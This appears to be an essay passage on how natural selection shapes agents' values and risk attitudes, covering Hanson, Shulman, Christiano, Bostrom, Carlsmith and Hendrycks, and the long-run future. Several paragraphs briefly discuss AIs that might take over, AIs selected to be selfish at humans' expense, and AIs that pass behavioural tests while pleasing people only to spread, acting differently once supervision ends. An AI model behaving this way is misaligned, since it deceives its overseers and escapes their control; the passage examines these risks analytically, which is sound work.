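A lineage that takes large risks can die out within a few trials. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes a standard biological model, borrowed from betting on horse races, in which a lineage divides its members among possible environments. A lineage maximizes its average size by staking everything on one environment, but it dies out if another occurs. Suppose one environment occurs 60% of the time and another 40%, and members prepared for the right one triple while the rest die. After 20 periods, a lineage that stakes everything on the more common environment has an average size of about 127,000 times its starting size, but a 99.996% chance of being extinct. A lineage that splits 60 to 40 cannot die out, and it typically grows about 5,000-fold over the same time.

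In Shulman's war, however, a winning lineage also destroys the lineages that refused to gamble. In Sinn's model, lineages never affect each other's growth, and Dai doubted that anyone could prove an equally general result for lineages that do. Suppose that 50 of 100 equal lineages are linear and 50 are cautious. The linear ones attack one after another, each with a 2% chance of destroying everyone else and a 98% chance of dying. The survivors share the resources of the dead. Every attack is worthwhile for a linear lineage, since even the last attacker would have only 1/51 of the resources, just under 2%, if it kept the peace. Each attack will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If one succeeds, a linear lineage will own everything, even though nearly all linear lineages will have died.

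Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about what would come after a victory. Shulman asked what growth factors Hanson had in mind for a singleton expanding into a limited and apparently empty region. Hanson replied that he was not talking about a singleton. But a lineage that had destroyed all its rivals would be a singleton, and it would face no more battles unless its own branches diverged and became rivals. Shulman added that if resources could grow without limit, for example by getting around the laws of thermodynamics, that possibility would dominate the calculations of both linear and logarithmic agents, so both would avoid fights that reduced their chance of achieving such growth.

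### Two meanings of "selected for"

Dai described a war in which linear and logarithmic creatures both get what they want. The universe has room for either 10^100 or 10^200 creatures, and everyone gives the larger size a probability of 0.0001. Each side chooses between a strategy that wins if the universe is small and one that wins if it is large. If both choose the same strategy, they reach a stalemate.

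The linear creatures choose the strategy for the large universe because it yields an average of 10^196 descendants, against about 10^100 for the small-universe strategy. The logarithmic creatures choose the strategy for the small universe because it gives them an average base-10 logarithm of 99.99, compared with 0.02 for the alternative, assuming a defeated side keeps one member and so has a logarithm of zero. The logarithmic creatures then win with a probability of 99.99%, but the linear creatures are far more numerous on average.

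Whether selection favours linear or logarithmic preferences here depends on whether "selected for" means having the most descendants on average or being the most likely to prevail. The second meaning suits Hanson's forecast better. The average matters more to someone who weighs each possible future by the number of creatures in it. It would also matter if every possible history were real, as in the many-worlds interpretation, because most creatures would then live in the rare histories where linear gambles paid off. A commenter named Hal asked whether human caution was therefore evidence about many worlds. Dai doubted that people have logarithmic preferences about descendants. He thought they are cautious about wealth because each extra unit produces fewer additional descendants.

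### Hanson's fallback claims

Late in the exchange, Hanson reduced his case against the prediction of terrible wars to three claims, one of which was that evolution would not obviously create creatures that care about the final outcome of history. Yudkowsky answered with AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that self-modifying AIs tend to become expected utility maximizers. But such an AI could maximize almost anything, so the argument does not refute Hanson. Yudkowsky thought only that linear valuation was fairly likely to emerge when nobody had specified an AI's goals exactly. He added that some minds might be satisficers, content with a good enough result, and would try to take over only if they were sure of winning or feared a strong threat.

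Hanson also claimed, correctly, that creatures that did care about the final outcome would not obviously be risk-neutral about it. Sinn's theorem is a clear counterexample to what people kept telling him, that evolution must select for creatures that maximize expected descendants. Hanson noted that the theorem extends to long blocks of interdependent periods, provided that each block is independent of the others. Selection then favours maximizing the average logarithm of growth over a whole block. He added that the blocks can be any length, but the result still requires many of them. If one block covers all of history, there is only one draw, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either risk neutrality or risk aversion.

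Hanson's remaining claim was that even creatures with linear final preferences would have to be rather confident that a conflict was the last before they were risk-neutral about the resources they could gain from it. This relies on the formula, and it fails for independent, multiplicative periods, in which linear creatures are risk-neutral however many conflicts lie ahead. Later conflicts can change their attitude when a lineage's prospects are not proportional to its size. If a moderate size is enough to win the later conflicts, linear creatures become cautious. For example, a lineage that has half of all resources, and will eventually win everything with 90% probability and otherwise end with nothing, would refuse to stake its half on a coin toss for the whole. Linear creatures become reckless if small lineages almost always lose. A lineage with 10% of resources but only a 1% chance of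 surviving the later conflicts to win everything would accept a 2% chance of total victory now.

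## Whether descendants would come to want descendants above all

In 2008 Hanson doubted that evolution would create creatures that care about the final outcome of history. By 2021 he expected our descendants to knowingly want more descendants, more than almost anything else. He argued this in *On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, and called the conclusion one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

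Hanson starts from the premise that, in the long run, selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves them more descendants than their rivals. If a creature acts on beliefs and values, selection pushes these towards a combination that makes it behave as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. It need behave this way only in the environments where the selection took place. Selection cannot separate preferences that lead to the same acts, as Yudkowsky insisted in 2008, so the premise leaves open what creatures will consciously want. Humans have so far managed with what Hanson calls a "big mess of opaque habits and desires".

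Hanson then argues that such a mess works badly when environments differ and keep changing. An appetite for sex reliably produced children until people had contraception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but most men do not. A creature that knew it wanted descendants would see such opportunities at once. Hanson concludes that, given enough further selection, this explicit desire will prevail, whether our descendants are biological or artificial.

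*Evolved Desires* predicted how patient and cautious future agents would be, but not what goal they would pursue. The 2021 post supplies that goal, which is to have descendants, and treats the earlier subject as a matter of details, such as how much weight agents give to different descendants and whether they mind correlated risks more than other risks. It also covers communities or work teams that reproduce as single units, and packages of genes and culture that spread together. In Hanson's example, a person whose actions make the colour purple more common is not succeeding in evolutionary terms if the other parts of the package behind those actions are becoming less common, because purple will eventually decline with them.

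The least secure step in Hanson's argument is the one from a mess of desires to an explicit desire for descendants. Bostrom mentions other ways humans might adapt to contraception, such as an instinctive aversion to it or a culture that forbids it and prizes large families. Either would raise the birth rate without anyone valuing descendants in the abstract. But each deals with a single change, while an explicit desire for descendants is useful after any change. Hanson's conclusion is therefore most plausible where conditions keep changing and selection still has time to work.

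### Growth as a means to something else

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a very different conclusion in 2013. He argued that selection favours patience but does not affect other long-range values, because anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they finally want. If one person hopes to fill the universe with happy people and a rival hopes to fill it with copies of himself, each must expand to stop the other. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Shulman with the first argument of this kind, in 2012, and Christiano with elaborating it.

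Christiano's explanation for why history looks different is that animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, and human parents cannot copy their values into their children. Agents able to do both could want almost anything and still compete.

Suppose two lineages of equal size own resources that yield 2% a year. One wants descendants, and the other wants to compose music but reinvests everything for 1,000 years so that it can compose more later. During those years the two behave identically, so selection favors neither. Then the musical lineage starts to spend half of its yearly return, so it grows by 1% a year while its rival still grows by 2%. After 500 years of spending, the musical lineage is about 145 times as rich as when it began to spend, but its rival is about 138 times as rich as the musical lineage.

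Christiano is right while a lineage is saving, but once it starts spending, Hanson is right. Hanson makes the same point about altruism. People who build a useful bridge at the expense of their own lineage's growth help civilization now, but they leave fewer people inclined to build the next one. Spending less only slows the decline. If the musical lineage diverted 0.01% of its resources each year, it would have 37% of its rival's wealth after 10,000 years and about 1/22,000 after 100,000. To keep up indefinitely, it would have to spend nothing, and so never compose any music.

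Waiting is also risky because the love of music doesn't affect behaviour while the lineage saves, so selection doesn't preserve it. If each branch has a 1% chance per generation of losing it for good, fewer than 1% of branches will still have it after 500 generations. Assadi compares goals that no longer serve a purpose to the feet whales lost. A far-sighted lineage would check its copies, and Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. He is less confident that anyone could predict how learning, enhancement or the exchange of mental parts would change what agents want. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, gives a fictional example from the game Universal Paperclips, in which the player's real antagonists are the Drifters, the player's own offspring whose values have changed.

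### The colonization frontier

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, from the same year as *Evolved Desires*, contains Hanson's most concrete picture of strong selection. It describes our descendants a million years from now, near the edge of a wave of colonization spreading out from Earth. Hanson assumes that technology has almost stopped improving and that useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. Colonists send a seed to an oasis, where it grows until it can send out seeds of its own. Hanson gives these assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

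The colonists who arrive first take the best oases, and slower ones fall behind. After many generations, only strategies close to the fastest possible remain at the edge. These colonists spend almost nothing on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave. However many seeds an oasis launches, on average only one survives to colonize another. As *Evolved Desires* would predict, the colonists tolerate the loss of most seeds but may be warier of uncertainty about a whole region.

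Colonists a little way behind the edge have a different attitude to risk. If the race has been intense, it has removed lineages that gave up when they fell behind. The colonists who remain love risk, and would gladly trade a moderate travel speed for a chance of going either much faster or much slower. They resemble a small lineage that accepts poor odds now because it faces near-certain defeat in later conflicts.

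None of this requires colonists to know that they want descendants. Hanson allows that they might have fixed tendencies, such as launching seeds of a certain speed a certain time after landing, or that some might want to win the race at any cost and calculate how to do it. If technology does not change and oases are similar, a fixed habit could do nearly as well as calculating. The stability that lets selection run for so long therefore weakens the case for an explicit desire. Calculating would help more where the density of oases changes, as at the edge of a galaxy, where colonists have to build up resources for leaner regions ahead.

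The musical lineage has better prospects far behind the frontier. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so the first colonists can hold it indefinitely. Leaving a few colonists behind hardly slows a lineage down, so selection against it is weak. These settlers may use their oasis for quite arbitrary purposes. Nearly all colonized space lies in this interior. If the race took up the outermost 1% of a sphere's radius, it would occupy only about 3% of the volume.

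A lineage could therefore race at the edge and leave composers behind, with a small loss of speed. In 2021 Hanson warned that people who put other things before reproduction would become a declining fraction of the future. On the frontier he describes, that decline stops wherever every oasis has an owner who can defend it. He adds that local selection might eventually favour some settlers over others, which could restart the decline inside an oasis, among the settlers' own branches.

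### Stopping selection or changing what wins

Hanson thinks governments alone would not end the competition. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour agents who were good at influencing it. It would favour agents who pleased the ruler under an autocracy, and agents who pleased the mob where mobs punished deviance. All of these agents would still want descendants, and would treat politics as a means to having them.

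The only way Hanson sees to avoid this outcome is to stop or drastically slow evolution by preventing the changes that drive it. This would take a strong civilization-wide government, and it would work only until that civilization met "grabby" aliens, Hanson's term for civilizations that keep expanding and transform the space they take. He also fears that a civilization that stands still in a changing universe would slowly rot, and he does not think stopping evolution is worth it. In a note added later, he allows that competition might have many stable outcomes, including some in which maximizing reproduction also serves other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain such an outcome for long.

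Bostrom had looked for a way to maintain one. He feared a future in which minds running as software hand their functions to specialized modules until no conscious being is left, and another in which endless work crowds out everything people enjoy for its own sake. He calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and such enjoyments. Rivals that care only about fitness might take these agents' resources and drive them to extinction. Or their numbers might not fall but their share might shrink, as happens to the musical lineage. Bostrom regards even this as a disaster, because the rivals would use up space and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

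Bostrom's remedy is to let selection continue but change what it rewards. A government could, for instance, tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Only a singleton could keep this up, because a country that favoured its less productive agents would fall behind countries that did not. The singleton would not have to freeze society, since it could permit experiments and step in when one turned out badly. He thinks a ban on new variants would not work, because people who care mainly about multiplying presumably exist already.

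Hanson's remark about politics raises a serious difficulty for this plan. A subsidy for eudaemonic minds also rewards any mind that can pass for one, and a tax gives those who pay it a reason to capture the government. Bostrom lists such capture among the dangers of leaving the matter to the market, but his singleton would face it too. It would have to recognize what it wanted to protect, and resist pressure, for as long as the policy lasted. Still, this problem is different from stagnation, and Hanson was too quick to treat a halt to evolution as the only alternative.

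Assadi widens the choice further. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent it, and so could strong coordination among separate powers. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey shared out their waters by drawing lots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the arrangement themselves. A strong advantage for defence would also do, because a group that nobody can conquer can afford to ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans may have kept their way of life for this reason. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of these are absent, its probability has a lower limit:

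P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of the three factors at 50% has to accept a probability of at least 12.5%. To get that minimum below 1% with equal factors, they would have to give each safeguard at least a 79% chance of existing where the earlier ones have failed. Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that humanity avoids both extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI.

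The limit does not apply to Hanson's forecast, because competition can spread a practice without changing what anyone wants. Assadi's historical example is farming, which displaced foraging because it fed more people on the same land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers. Hanson is right only if competition continues and an explicit desire for descendants outcompetes the alternatives.

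Strong defence would let the musical lineage make music without fear of conquest. Assadi suggests that groups might compete hard for a time and turn to their own values once they are safe. They might be safe in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another, or much sooner if Hanson is right that an oasis is hard to conquer. However, safety protects only what a lineage already owns, and will not give it a share of the space that rivals claimed while it was making music.

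A government that wanted to prevent the race altogether would have to act early. Hanson says the crucial period is when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the region near Earth is growing quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once that growth slows, the fastest colonists can no longer be caught. The government would also have to last a very long time. Assadi observes that even a million years is only a tiny part of the time in which the Earth can support life.

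### Value drift with and without AI

Values can also change for reasons unrelated to the number of descendants they bring. On *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson asked readers who want to understand a future with AI to imagine first that people had permanently prevented any AI that might take control. He expects values to drift a long way even then. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in a 2024 essay. Competition, accident, and economic and technological change have dramatically changed human values, and Hanson thinks reasoned reflection played only a small part. The same forces will make people ten generations from now very different from us. Hanson regards fearing AIs much more than those people as a prejudice against outsiders, which he calls "othering". He returned to the theme in a September 2026 post on *Overcoming Bias*, *Don't Other AIs*.

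Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they could think them through. But if Hanson is right that our descendants, left to themselves, will build a world that is worthless by our standards, Carlsmith argues, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. People today may be glad that the Greeks did not fix their values for them, but this proves little, since almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximize suffering, would be glad of the process that gave it its values.

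Carlsmith argues that a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If someone could convince Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would be pleased that later generations had been free to abolish it. Hanson cannot use this defence, because he denies that reason drives the change. He seems committed to saying both that the Greeks would be appalled and that we should follow their example.

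This objection weakens Hanson's advice but not his forecast. *On Evolved Values* gives him a partial answer, since someone who expects control to end in stagnation can accept drift as the smaller loss. Whether it is smaller depends on how bad the drifted future would be. If that future would be worthless by our standards, a slowly decaying civilization that kept some of our values would be better. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling later generations. He is more critical of Hanson's optimism about AI, and thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have roughly human values from the fact that they will have to fit into the human economy.

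Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued for pessimism on evolutionary grounds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AIs vary, new versions inherit traits from old ones, and some versions spread more than others, so AIs are subject to natural selection. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt whatever performs best and give up oversight that slows them down. Hendrycks expects the AIs that spread furthest to be selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at the expense of others, even if no one designed them to. He doubts that kinship and reciprocity, which helped make humans cooperative, would lead AIs to cooperate with humans.

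The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this kind of selection is much closer to domestication than to selection in the wild. People with foresight choose which AIs to develop and copy, and they may choose docile and obedient ones even in a fiercely competitive market. Friederich and Boudry agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

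Domestication is a fair description as long as people do the choosing, and it shows that competition between companies need not produce selfish products. It is less reassuring about motives, because an AI that likes to please people and one that pleases them in order to spread will both pass a test of behaviour, just as Hanson's mob-pleasers pass for sincere. The two would behave differently only after supervision ended. Under domestication, the outcome also depends on what the breeders want, which may be drifting.

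### When selection is too weak

Since 2024 Hanson has written mostly about this human drift. He set out the thesis in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay in the magazine Quillette. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he starts with old people's discovery that the world has changed within their lifetime, even in what seemed to be its deepest values.

His explanation is that members of a society share its basic norms, so selection has to act on whole cultures. This requires many different cultures, some of which fail. In the past there were thousands, and famine, disease and war destroyed those with harmful norms. Modern cultures have largely merged and rarely die, while their norms keep changing. Hanson summarizes the idea in the title of a September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's attempt to restate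 the thesis, also identifies the lack of cultural variation and selection pressure. Hanson's main example of a harmful result is falling fertility.

Suppose a norm starts at the point that suits its culture best and moves one step in a random direction each generation. After 25 generations it will typically be about five steps away, and after 100 about ten. If there are many cultures, and those that drift furthest keep failing and giving way to those that drift least, most will stay near the starting point. A single world culture has no rivals to replace it, so its norm keeps drifting.

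In 2021 Hanson thought that halting selection would take a strong central government. His later work implies that a shared world culture has weakened selection without anyone deciding to weaken it, with a result much like the rot he feared. The two forecasts are compatible, because *On Evolved Values* predicts that descendants will want descendants above all only after sufficient selection. But for the next few centuries they point in opposite directions, since people may come to care less about having descendants during that time.

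Hanson calls a norm maladaptive when it harms the survival of the culture that holds it. People who hold such a norm may see no fault in it, and even after reflection they might still endorse longer schooling or later marriage, whatever the effect on the birth rate. Hanson himself finds it painful to discover such norms in his own culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that he will remain loyal to his loved ones but can no longer be loyal to his culture, including its key norms and status markers.

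Hanson's latest posts discuss remedies. In *Directed Culture Trials* (15 October 2026), he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation". If they don't, selection will resume whenever a civilization breaks up, and the creatures that eventually want descendants above all may come from cultures that replaced ours.
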